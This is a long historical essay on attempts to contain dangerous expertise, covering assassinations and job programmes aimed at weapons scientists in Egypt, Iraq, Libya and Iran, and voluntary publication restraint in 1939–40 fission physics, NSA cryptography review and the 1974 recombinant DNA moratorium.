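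Bergman is right to say "perhaps". Most of the violence took place between the summer of 1962 and early 1963, and the main departures came a year later. By then Egypt had fallen behind with salaries and tried to stop some people from leaving. It had also quarrelled over money with the arms dealer who recruited many of the specialists, and he told them to go home. Pilz's contract was due to expire in the summer of 1964 anyway. Fear could still have mattered, because a frightened engineer might have waited until he had a job to go to. JTA, a Jewish news agency, reported that Germans who stayed in Cairo denied that higher pay had lured their colleagues home and claimed that two people were applying for every vacancy, but these Germans had an obvious interest in saying so.

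Riegler thinks Mossad sabotage was not the main reason Egypt's missile project failed. Egypt had no precision industry to make the parts, and the project had technical and staffing problems and went over budget. None of the missiles entered service, because the engineers never solved the guidance problem.

The aircraft programme supports his view. Most of the known attacks were on people connected with the rockets, and the aircraft teams stayed much longer. They still had about 250 foreign technicians in mid-1967. They also failed, and in 1969 Egypt dismissed them and bought Soviet fighters. The comparison is imperfect, since a supersonic fighter is a different machine from a rocket and the aircraft teams had lost many people to budget cuts. Still, it suggests that keeping the rocket engineers would not have given Egypt a working missile.

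Some Israeli officials had reached a similar conclusion by March 1965. They told Austrian diplomats privately that the Austrian aircraft engineers were less valuable than people had assumed, and that Nasser might find a better team if they left. They said it would be clumsy to stop him from wasting his money. They could not say this in public, and Shimon Peres, then deputy defence minister, was still publicly demanding that Austria bring its citizens home and threaten to take away their citizenship.

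Austria's foreign minister, Bruno Kreisky, refused to restrict anyone's choice of job but said he might ask Austrian industry to make tempting offers. In July 1965 the head of the engine team, Ferdinand Brandner, told him that Egypt had run out of foreign currency and that he was sending half his people home. Brandner asked whether Austria's state-owned industries could use 50 of them. They were leaving more because of Egypt's shortage of money than because of any Austrian offer.

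### Iraq after 2003

When American forces overthrew Saddam Hussein in April 2003, the United States had more than a decade of experience with Soviet weapons scientists. In Iraq it first detained and interrogated scientists, and only later offered them grants. By then, some had gone to Syria, Sudan and other countries, and the head of Iraq's long-range missile programme had reportedly fled to Iran, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A $20 million carrot to keep WMD scientists in Iraq*.

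The State Department announced its programme for Iraqi weapons scientists on 18 December 2003. According to the department's *Redirection of Iraqi Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Experts* (2003), the programme was meant to keep the scientists from helping "countries of concern" and to use their skills in rebuilding Iraq. A new office in Baghdad, the Iraqi International Center for Science and Industry, would first pay scientists stipends to attend training and seminars, then fund civilian projects such as a desalination plant. The Washington Times (2003) reported a budget of $2 million for the first six months and up to $20 million for the later projects.

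American troops had found no stockpiles of unconventional weapons in Iraq, but the people who had once worked on them were still there. Estimates of their number varied. The State Department's spokesman spoke of hundreds of eligible Iraqis. Jonathan Tucker, a biological weapons expert, told Jaffe, in *US sponsors Iraqi scientists*, that more than a thousand people with doctorates had trained in weapons work.

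By 2009, after more than five years of work in Iraq, the programme had engaged just over 140 scientists, technicians and engineers, according to a leaked State Department cable, *Transition of the Iraq Scientist Engagement Program (ISEP)* (2009). If Tucker's estimate is right, it had reached at most one in seven of the people with doctorates alone, though the share would be much higher if only a few hundred Iraqis were eligible. The cable proposed expanding the programme to people who had never worked on weapons but had skills that could be useful for them.

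The Energy Department ran a smaller effort alongside it, under the IPP. By May 2007 it had spent about $2.7 million and approved 29 projects, on subjects such as radon exposure, radioactive contamination in Baghdad's watershed and wheat that tolerates salty soil. GAO reported that the projects were short because of the security situation, and that most had no commercial potential. Scientists who took part therefore got temporary work in a country they might well have wanted to leave for reasons unrelated to weapons.

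In April 2004, the American-led occupation authority proposed a much larger set of projects for Iraqi weapons scientists, with a budget of $102 million to $113 million over several years. But NTI found it difficult to establish how much anyone had spent on employing the scientists.

Slow planning was one reason for the poor results. American officials were still drafting proposals in November 2003, seven months after Baghdad fell. Congress had not prepared either. In 2002 the Senate had voted to let the Pentagon spend up to $50 million of its threat reduction money outside the former Soviet Union, but the House objected and the provision was dropped, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*. The Energy Department later started projects in Iraq without explicit authority from Congress.

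The Iraqi programme started faster than the Moscow center had, but its eight-month delay was much more damaging because the invasion had removed Iraq's government. In Russia, the government still guarded the borders, ran the institutes and paid at least some wages while scientists waited for their first grants.

Scientists also had to trust an offer from people who had recently been arresting their colleagues. Eight Iraqi scientists were still in American custody on the day of the announcement. A State Department official told The Christian Science Monitor that the department did not want people to be afraid of the programme. The official who set up the Baghdad center told the United States Institute of Peace that it was outside the Green Zone, the fortified district where the occupation authority had its headquarters. This location presumably made the center easier for Iraqis to visit but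 harder to protect.

### Libya after 2004

Libya agreed in December 2003 to give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. The US Energy Department thought that about 200 of the country's former weapons scientists posed a risk. Libya's government stayed in power and told the Americans that it would keep paying its former weapons scientists, so the department concentrated on converting facilities. At Tajura, Libya's former nuclear research centre, it helped staff move into seawater desalination and water chemistry.

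The host government's consent made the work possible, but the spending was inefficient. By May 2007 the Energy Department had spent $934,000 on five Libyan projects, and about $910,000, or 97 percent, had gone to its own laboratories in the United States. It had spent only about $24,000 in Libya, or $120 for each of the 200 scientists. The department acknowledged that it was exceeding Congress's 35 percent limit on the laboratories' share and said it would continue to do so in Libya while it sought to clear up "perceived ambiguities" in the law.

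The low spending in Libya matters less than it would have in Russia, because the Libyan scientists were not short of pay. But their security depended on a government that might not last. The department planned to finish in 2009. In September 2011, weeks after rebels took Tripoli, Sandia National Laboratories (2011) still listed reducing the brain drain from Iraq and Libya among the goals of its work there.

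### The killing of Iranian nuclear scientists

On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities and killed several of its leading nuclear scientists, some of them at home. The Israeli military said the next day that nine had died. By 25 June the count was at least 14, according to Arab News' *Israel killed at least 14 scientists in an unprecedented attack* (2025).

That July, the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, published the fullest list of the dead, with 19 names, in *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*. The Israeli military had named eleven of them and Iranian media the other eight. All eleven on the Israeli list had links to SPND, the defence research organisation that took over from Iran's original nuclear weapons programme after 2003, and nine had worked in the original programme. The institute found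 no evidence that any of the other eight had belonged to SPND or the original programme. One of the eight was the wife of a scientist on the Israeli list, and another, an expert in artificial intelligence, may have died only because he was in a neighbouring building.

Six of the eleven specialized in explosives, the field in which Danilenko was accused of helping Iran. Four knew how to make the device that starts the chain reaction in a bomb. At least three had doctorates from Russia, which fits Carrigan's argument about foreign training.

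The institute argued that Iran would find this loss much harder to repair than earlier ones. Attacks before the war had killed six scientists, mostly between 2010 and 2012 and in 2020, and the institute considered those losses manageable in the long term. This time Israel killed many senior people at once and destroyed documents and equipment. The institute thought only a few people had known how all the parts of the secret programme fitted together. Israel also used social media to warn a much larger group of scientists that they would die if they worked on nuclear weapons, and it offered informants rewards and safety.

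This is a plausible argument from tacit knowledge. Good weapons designers take years to train, and Iran had never tested a bomb, so it probably had few people to spare. But ten of the eleven men had held university posts, and the institute itself describes how one of them, Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, helped build up university research partly to supply recruits for secret work. The men's average age was 60, and many of their students must have learned at least part of what they knew.

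Iranian officials disagreed about the damage. One said hundreds of scientists could replace the dead. The president of Shahid Beheshti University, which lost five professors, admitted filling the gap would take time. Israel's ambassador to France claimed the deaths had set the programme back by "quite a number of years", while analysts quoted by Dawn said Iran had other scientists who could take over.

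An early American intelligence assessment found that the war's airstrikes had set Iran's nuclear program back only "maybe a few months", according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*. President Trump rejected the assessment. It seems to have concerned mainly enriched uranium and centrifuges, so it does not settle the argument about the scientists. A country can keep its uranium and still lack people who know how to turn it into a weapon. None of these estimates separates the effect of the killings from the effect of losing buildings, equipment and documents.

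There is little sign that the earlier attacks frightened the most committed scientists into quitting. Abbasi-Davani narrowly survived an assassination attempt in 2010. The next year he became head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, and shortly before his death he said on television that he would work on nuclear weapons if asked. He was probably not typical. Younger physicists may have quietly chosen other fields, so nobody can count the people the killings deterred.

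### Moral and legal objections

Steven R. David, a political scientist, defended the killings by saying that German and Japanese leaders in the Second World War "would not have hesitated to kill the scientists working on the Manhattan Project". He is surely right, but what Nazi Germany would have done is a poor guide to what is permissible. A better defence is that killing a few people who are building a nuclear weapon might prevent very many other deaths. This defence works only if the weapon is likely to be built, the killings would actually stop it and there is no less violent way to do so. The Egyptian case shows that a government can misjudge the first condition, since Israel sent bombs to people whose rockets could not be aimed, and its fears grew because of a fraud's claims.

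The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians unless they are taking a direct part in hostilities. Lawyers generally do not regard weapons research as direct participation, though some would make an exception for a scientist whose work is decisive. Scientists who belong to the armed forces may also be lawful targets. Abbasi-Davani joined the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's military, after the 1979 revolution, but most of the men on the Israeli list also taught at universities, and their status is harder to judge. The attacks before 2025 are harder to defend because they took place outside open war, when killing a suspect without trial is ordinarily murder.

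An attack on a lawful target is still illegal if the expected harm to civilians is excessive. On 13 June Israel struck the home of Mohammad Reza Sedighi Saber, killing his 17-year-old son but not him. Eleven days later, shortly before the ceasefire, a second strike killed him in northern Iran. That strike destroyed four homes, killed nine people and injured 33, according to an Iranian official quoted by Haaretz (2025).

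### When a scientist can safely say yes

A threat changes what someone does only if he believes that he will be safe once he complies. Goercke could believe this, at least in principle, because Ben-Gal had promised Goercke's children as much and West Germany was a safe country where he could find work. The Iranian scientists were working at home for their own government, so one who wanted to stop would have had to refuse that government, which could call him a traitor. He might also reasonably have wondered whether his past was already enough to get him killed, since nine of the eleven men on Israel's list had served in a programme that officially ended more than twenty years earlier.

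The killings have also made it harder to make offers to Iranian scientists. By August 2025 Iran had moved surviving scientists to safe houses in Tehran and the north, according to Iran International's *Iran moves surviving nuclear scientists to safe houses* (2025). A grant programme like the one for Soviet weapons scientists would need the Iranian government to identify these people and let foreigners visit them. The government has reason to refuse, because Israel has just used such information to kill other scientists. It may be easier to start with joint civilian research, at first involving only scientists who have no secrets to protect. Weiner noted in her Arms Control Association article that some American policymakers saw joint civilian research as a way to start talking to North Korea, and to gain confidence that other countries' nuclear energy programmes were not hiding weapons work.

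If Iran's government collapsed, foreign governments would no longer need its consent to make offers to its scientists, but the danger of a brain drain would be greater. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association told Fox News that the risk of nuclear material reaching the black market was low for now, but could rise if the government collapsed or the country became seriously unstable. Foreign governments would then face much the same problem as in Iraq. They would have to find the scientists within weeks, before other buyers did, and persuade them that an offer from the West was not a way of locating them for the next attack.

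## Asking scientists not to publish

In 1939, physicists who feared a German atomic bomb could only try to keep useful results out of print, since they had no jobs to offer German scientists and no way to threaten them. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had come to England to escape Nazi persecution and later moved to New York, led the attempt.

Szilard had worried about nuclear weapons since 1933, when he thought of a chain reaction, in which a neutron hits a nucleus and releases two more neutrons, which hit other nuclei. He patented the idea, and in 1936 he got the British Admiralty to keep the patent secret. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) treats this as a reasonably good precedent for current work on risks from AI, because most scientists at the time took little interest in the danger.

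In 1935 Szilard also suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries should show dangerous results only to each other. The historian Spencer Weart told the story in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), using the participants' letters and recollections. Leading British physicists thought the chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the versions Szilard then had in mind. They also suspected that he wanted the patent for the money.

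### The campaign of 1939

In January 1939 Szilard learned that scientists in Germany had split the uranium nucleus. He saw at once that this process, fission, should release neutrons and might therefore sustain a chain reaction. He thought Enrico Fermi, at Columbia University in New York, and Frédéric Joliot, in Paris, were the two people most likely to look for the neutrons.

Fermi's first response was "Nuts!" Szilard and a colleague, Isidor Rabi, went to ask him why. Fermi said a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, perhaps 10 percent. Rabi answered that 10 percent was not remote "if it means that we may die of it". In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard said that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

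On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot that physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject, and he would cable if anyone agreed on a plan. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot on other business and mentioned that he was working on fission, but did not bring up secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, so the Paris team assumed Szilard had given up. In mid-March they reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

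Szilard and Walter Zinn had also detected these neutrons at Columbia on 3 March, and Fermi's group confirmed the result with a different experiment. The Columbia physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and another Hungarian, Edward Teller, pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi found the idea repellent but said he would accept the majority's wish. Then they heard about the French article, and Fermi decided there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons released per fission, on which a chain reaction depends.

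They left the decision to George Pegram, the head of the physics department. While he hesitated, Szilard's friends recruited other laboratories. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré, cabled a detailed proposal to Paris. Authors would still send papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts.

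The organisers secured the support they needed from everyone except the French. Two prominent British physicists promised to help. Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could make a fission bomb or keep the results secret, but he drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to wait before publishing. A group in Washington that was also studying fission agreed to cooperate. The organisers also brought in John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, who saw nearly every important physics paper in the United States.

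### Why the Paris group published

Joliot's team replied around 5 April that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already reported the Washington group's work in February. This was a misunderstanding, since the Washington physicists had found neutrons that appear some seconds after fission, which are too few to sustain a chain reaction. But a news release had wrongly described the French discovery as a confirmation of theirs. Szilard cabled an explanation, and Joliot answered, "my opinion is to publish now".

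The official American history of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, gives a different reason. It says that someone had sent a letter to the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the agreement, but the cables support Weart's version.

The team had other reasons to publish besides the news release. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy. He and his colleagues thought nuclear power was much closer than a bomb, and they feared losing the funding to develop it if someone else published first. They did not expect everyone to keep to an unprecedented pact, especially one that seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have carried more weight. They also doubted that manuscripts passing between four countries would stay out of German and Soviet hands.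 Publishing was also how they worked with Fermi, which a member of the team calls "a kind of collaboration by publication" in an interview on the Nuclear Museum's website.

According to Weart, only Paris and Columbia were doing experiments to look for these neutrons, although the French and Fermi both believed that physicists everywhere were. An agreement between the two laboratories could therefore have kept the number of neutrons unpublished for a while, though nobody can say how long.

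Pegram also decided in favour of publication, partly because of another misunderstanding. Szilard had told Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist in Illinois, about the Columbia results and sworn him to secrecy. Rabi discovered that Goldhaber knew and wrongly concluded that the results were no longer secret.

On 22 April, *Nature* published the French estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5. Many physicists now took chain reactions seriously. One of them warned the British government, and three German scientists wrote to the education ministry and the war office in Berlin. Weart blamed the article for setting off official research in both countries.

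Szilard could not have hidden the general idea of a bomb even if he had succeeded completely. *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a historical article on reactions to the discovery, describes the prospect of an enormously destructive bomb as common knowledge. He could have kept back only the measurements that made such a bomb look practical, but it was a measurement that prompted the Germans to write to Berlin.

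### The Breit committee

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but American scientists continued. Szilard asked the US government's new uranium committee to address this and suggested extra pay for young physicists, who would lose more than older ones by not publishing. In April 1940 an admiral who attended one of the committee's meetings told him that the scientists could censor themselves if they thought it necessary.

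By then Szilard had begun delaying publications, starting with his own. In February he had sent the *Physical Review* a paper arguing that a reactor made of uranium and graphite would probably work, and asked Tate not to print it yet. He also used the paper to put pressure on the government, through a letter Albert Einstein wrote for the White House warning that it would appear unless someone held it up. Szilard then persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to withhold a doctoral thesis that was already in proof.

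In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a uranium reactor would produce a new fissionable element, now called plutonium. Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it. He agreed to delay publication.

But Szilard could only ask people he knew about. On 15 June two physicists at Berkeley published their discovery of neptunium, the first step toward plutonium. They had not connected their work with fission, so they had not thought to keep it secret. Scientists as far away as Britain protested.

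Gregory Breit, a University of Wisconsin physicist who had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences, proposed to its National Research Council that a committee advise journal editors on sensitive papers. The Smyth Report dates this proposal to a meeting in April 1940, while Weart puts it around the beginning of June. According to both, the system was in place by the summer of 1940, well over a year before the United States entered the war.

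Editors who were unsure about a paper on fission sent it to Breit. He usually circulated it to the other five members of his subcommittee, who included Pegram and Szilard's friend Eugene Wigner, and then told the editor whether to print it. The subcommittee approved some harmless papers. Breit told editors he expected that the withheld papers would eventually be published, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

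The arrangement was entirely voluntary. Weart wrote that physicists ran it without any government participation, but this is slightly overstated because one member, Lyman Briggs, directed the National Bureau of Standards. Within a few weeks, the arrangement had stopped sensitive publication on fission in the United States. The committee soon received hardly any papers because most physicists had moved into war work.

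### The graphite question

The most famous withheld result concerned graphite. A reactor of the kind Szilard had in mind needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen and was very scarce. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Anderson found that carbon absorbed few enough neutrons for graphite to look promising. When Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the value, Fermi lost his temper. But this time Pegram sided with Szilard, and Fermi kept the value secret.

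In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen did a similar experiment in Heidelberg and concluded that carbon would hardly work as a moderator. The Germans turned to heavy water and never got enough of it. Weart thought the war might conceivably have gone differently if Fermi's value had been published.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute that Bothe's mistake kept Germany from building a working reactor. They reconstructed his experiment from wartime reports and simulated it on a computer. Bothe had placed a neutron source inside a sphere of graphite bricks, measured how far the neutrons travelled and calculated how strongly the graphite absorbed them. His result was 9.2 millibarns, a measure of how likely a nucleus is to capture a neutron. To find how much of this came from impurities, he burned some of the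 graphite and measured the ash, which accounted for 1.7 millibarns. He attributed the other 7.5 to the carbon.

The modern value for pure carbon is about 3.2 millibarns. Bothe's error had two causes. He used too low a value for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons, which made his absorption figure about a fifth too high. Fermi made nearly the same mistake. Bothe's graphite also contained boron, which absorbs neutrons extremely well. Some of the boron escaped as gas when he burned the graphite, so it was missing from the ash and he attributed its absorption to the carbon. Scientists did not understand how this happened until the 1950s.

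Bothe was therefore badly wrong about carbon, but not about the graphite he had. Park and colleagues put its true absorption at 7.7 millibarns, compared with 4.1 for the best American graphite in 1942. Carbon itself accounts for 3.2 millibarns of each figure, so the impurities in the German graphite absorbed five times as much as those in the American.

The Americans owed most of this advantage to an unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania. The German manufacturer had used American coke until imports stopped in January 1940, and later had to use material derived from coal. Heating graphite to very high temperatures removes many impurities, but not boron. According to EPJ's *Revisiting the failure of Germany’s wartime nuclear program*, Fermi's tests in January 1941 were as discouraging as Bothe's, and the Americans found the low-boron coke later that year.

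German physicists would have learned from Fermi's value that carbon itself was probably not the problem and that they should look for impurities. But they already had reason to suspect this. Werner Heisenberg had predicted a value of 3 millibarns in 1939, and a few months after Bothe's experiment Wilhelm Hanle found boron in the same type of graphite. Bothe apparently never heard of Hanle's result directly. An American publication would have been harder to overlook, and it might have persuaded the German army to search for purer coke. Even then, it might not have changed the course of the war, because the search might well have failed.

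A Siemens manager told Heisenberg in 1947 that the company could have supplied a small amount of purer graphite in 1940. Park and colleagues think the manager may have meant graphite heated to a higher temperature, which would still have contained the boron.

### Flerov and the missing papers

Secrecy could also alert people to the research it was meant to hide. Georgy Flerov was a Soviet physicist who had helped discover in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits on its own. In 1942, while a lieutenant in the Red Army, he noticed that recent foreign journals no longer carried articles on nuclear physics. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a weapon, and wrote to Stalin urging him to restart Soviet research and build an atomic bomb. The army recalled him from the front in 1943, after Soviet intelligence had confirmed his suspicion, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году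 родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*.

Flerov's letter probably did not start the Soviet programme. Soviet spies had been reporting on British and American work since shortly after the German invasion of June 1941, and in *Bomb geographies*, Högselius and Klüppelberg attribute the Kremlin's growing interest to those reports. Flerov's inference would have been more useful to a government without such good spies.

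Open publication had helped Soviet scientists too. In February 1941 another physicist, V.A. Maslov, appealed to the defence commissar for a programme on military uses of atomic energy. He based his case on recent research, most of it published abroad (*Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*, 1941).

Breit's committee could hardly have avoided the gap in the journals that Flerov noticed. It could approve harmless papers, but by 1942 few physicists were writing any. Even without censorship, an attentive reader might have wondered why so few were publishing.

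### Voluntary review in cryptography

American cryptographers received a similar request in the late 1970s, this time from the government. The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, and until then few others had worked in the field. But banks and other companies had begun to need encryption, and university researchers were inventing powerful new methods. The NSA feared that foreign governments would read their papers and adopt codes it could not break, or discover that their existing codes were weak. It was also designing equipment to last until 2030, which new theory could make unsafe sooner.

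The first warning came in a 1977 letter to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which was about to hold a symposium with several papers on cryptography. The writer, Joseph Meyer, said the speakers and the institute might be prosecuted under arms export law. He gave only his home address but turned out to work for the NSA. The agency's director later said it had not tried to suppress research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own. The symposium went ahead, but faculty members presented some of their graduate students' papers so that the universities would support the speakers if anyone went to court.

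In 1978 the US Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, to keep an encryption device secret. He risked a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he described it to anyone except federal agents. The office gave no reason and did not say how he could appeal. It withdrew the order that June after protests.

In 1980 the NSA objected to two grant proposals at the National Science Foundation, which funds American university research. The NSA suggested that the researchers, Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, apply to it for the money instead. The foundation funded both but required Adleman to submit any potentially secret results for review, which could take up to 60 days. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to these terms and negotiated different ones. MIT pointed out that it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA whenever it sent them to other experts for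 comment (Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*).

The NSA wanted a system that covered everyone. In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a study group of nine people, including mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer. The group rejected compulsory review. Its members had no security clearances and felt they could not judge how much secrecy the NSA needed. They also thought researchers were more likely to cooperate with a voluntary scheme.

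Under the scheme they recommended, authors would send manuscripts to the NSA at the same time as to a journal. The agency would return them promptly, with whatever reasons it could give for any changes or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a five-member committee, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor publishers would have to take part or accept the result. Davida, who was in the group, voted against the plan because he feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review.

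By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers, objected to two, and settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. But Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, called the scheme a failure, quoting a 1982 book that said the researchers it was meant for had "all but officially ignored" it. This is hard to reconcile with 46 papers in a field that published fewer than 100 a year. Perhaps a few institutions that were used to sharing papers with the NSA, such as MIT, submitted most of them. Submissions may also have fallen after 1982, when Wallerstein's count stops.

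Neither side liked the scheme much. Many researchers regarded it as censorship, and one turned down a National Science Foundation grant because he feared that the NSA would control his work. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through, since authors did not have to send it their papers and journals were considering the manuscripts at the same time. As more companies entered the field, such a paper became more likely and researchers had more reason to publish it. The NSA threatened to enforce stricter laws instead. But the Justice Department had already concluded, in a non-binding 1978 memorandum, that using the arms export rules to censor private cryptographers was unconstitutional.

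### When restraint held

Restraint was easiest when few people had to agree. In 1940 Breit could reach nearly all American physicists through a handful of journals. American officials also approached journals about two influenza papers in 2011 and 2012. Wallerstein thought the cryptography scheme would be hard to copy elsewhere because there were only a few dozen cryptographers, most of them knew each other, and the NSA had the expertise to judge their papers.

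Scientists also had to agree on the danger. Szilard's argument hardly changed between 1939 and 1940, but Germany conquered much of Europe during that time. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, but now the country was "essentially on a war basis". Cryptographers faced no such shared emergency, and the NSA could not fully explain its fears without revealing secrets.

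It helped to be specific about what to withhold. Pierce noted that in the Second World War the US government issued a narrow, voluntary censorship code listing the kinds of military information the press should leave out, and editors generally complied.

It also mattered who asked. Szilard had no job or home in early 1939, so the French could dismiss his plan as a private venture. Breit was an established physicist backed by a committee of colleagues. The NSA had its own interest in the outcome, and it had to persuade people who had just seen the government threaten Davida with prison.

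Breit's promise of later publication made it easier for authors to cooperate, but when the war ended five years later, the Smyth Report still expressed only the hope that at least some of the papers could be published. Established scientists could wait more easily than a student like Anderson, and Szilard's idea of paying young physicists not to publish seems never to have been adopted.

None of this helped much when someone else was ready to publish. Fermi gave up on secrecy in 1939 as soon as he heard about the French article. American press censorship in the First World War largely failed because the information appeared in publications that had not joined the scheme. Even a court order was not enough in 1979. The US government obtained one to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the design of nuclear weapons, but asked the court to lift it after another source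 made the information public.

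## Voluntary moratoria in biology

The physicists who withheld their fission results from publication in 1940 kept doing the experiments. In 1974 a group of molecular biologists made the harder request that colleagues everywhere stop certain experiments until someone had found out whether they were dangerous.

### The recombinant DNA letter

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was one of the first to make it, and was working with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in laboratory animals. Robert Pollack, at Cold Spring Harbor, worried that such DNA might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that laboratories use constantly and that also lives in the human gut. Berg put off further experiments because he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe, according to the National Library of Medicine's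 *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

Berg's decision applied only to his own work. By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had put a gene for resistance to the antibiotic tetracycline into *E. coli* using a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy and sometimes pass to each other. Other scientists soon asked for plasmids, and some of them were planning the tumour-virus experiments that Berg had given up. "I was really shocked," Berg said in Time's *Doomsday*.

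Scientists at a 1973 conference had already asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the academy turned to Berg. He met a small group at MIT in April 1974, and that July *Science* published their letter, with eleven signatures. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two kinds of experiment:

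- making plasmids that would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that those strains did not already have, or that would combine resistances to clinically useful antibiotics in ways not found in nature
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria

They treated the joining of ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA more leniently. They said scientists should weigh such experiments carefully but could go ahead. The rest of molecular biology could continue as before.

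The signatories said the moratorium should last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to keep the new molecules from spreading. They asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up a committee to study the risks and write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the delay would prevent some worthwhile experiments.

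Cohen and Boyer signed the letter, although the deferred work included obvious next steps for their own method. Because the signers were giving something up and knew the experiments well enough to say exactly which ones worried them, their request had a credibility that the National Security Agency lacked when it asked cryptographers to submit their papers.

### Whether scientists complied

Many scientists protested against the moratorium, but the National Library of Medicine says that they "universally observed" it. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) repeats the claim for both universities and industry, but its source is a 2008 article by Berg, who organised the moratorium. Nobody inspected laboratories, so the usual evidence of perfect compliance is Berg's own account.

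He was probably right about open science. Few laboratories could do the experiments in 1974, the scientists in them knew each other, and a scientist who broke the moratorium would have gained little without publishing the result. The wait was also short. Seven months after the letter appeared, scientists met to decide whether to resume the experiments.

Five Soviet scientists came to the international meeting and joined its consensus. According to Vermeer, the delegation remarked that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. At about this time the Soviet government set up Biopreparat to hide much of its biological weapons work. Biopreparat's scientists went on to use genetic engineering to make dangerous bacteria resistant to antibiotics, which was close to the first kind of experiment Berg's group had asked everyone to defer. Because a secret programme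 had no need to publish, Western biologists could not have known whether any of this work took place during the moratorium.

### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

The meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar Conference Center in California. About 150 scientists attended, along with several lawyers and 16 journalists. After four days, most of the scientists agreed that the research should resume under strict rules. An NIH committee then worked out the details, and NIH issued its guidelines in July 1976.

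The guidelines assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment and a level of biological containment. Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, which required airlocks, protective clothing and showers on the way out. Biological containment relied on the choice of bacteria. At the lowest level, EK1, scientists had to use a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* that rarely settles in the human bowel. For EK2, they needed a version so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. For EK3, they also had to confirm its safety by feeding it to animals.

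Scientists who ignored the moratorium would have risked their reputations. Those who ignored the guidelines also risked their money, since NIH paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA research and could withdraw its support. (It had no such hold over a company that took no federal money.)

Within a few years researchers had enough experience to conclude that the dangers were minimal, and NIH could relax the rules because the guidelines included a procedure for amending them. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, turned against the restrictions. He said he would sooner eat grams of the bacteria than be licked by a neighbour's dog. *The Doomsday Organism*, a 2026 magazine article by Zadeh, quotes his complaint that colleagues were deferring research because of "unknown and unquantifiable dangers".

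Watson turned out to be right about the bacteria, but nobody could have known this in 1974. The moratorium delayed some research by months, and finding out was worth that short delay. Berg later argued that the early caution had helped the technology succeed by reassuring the public. That is plausible, though the publicity around the letter also alarmed people who had never heard of recombinant DNA.

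### Who decided what the question was

Critics of Asilomar object more to scientists making the decisions themselves than to the caution they showed. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that the scientists were making public policy in private. The 1974 letter dealt only with biohazards, and its signatories did not ask whether anyone should eventually change human genes, whether armies would use the technology or who would profit from it. By treating the matter as one of laboratory safety, they made molecular biologists the natural experts and made NIH, which wanted the research to succeed, the natural regulator. It also meant that a technical solution could be enough for the research to go ahead.

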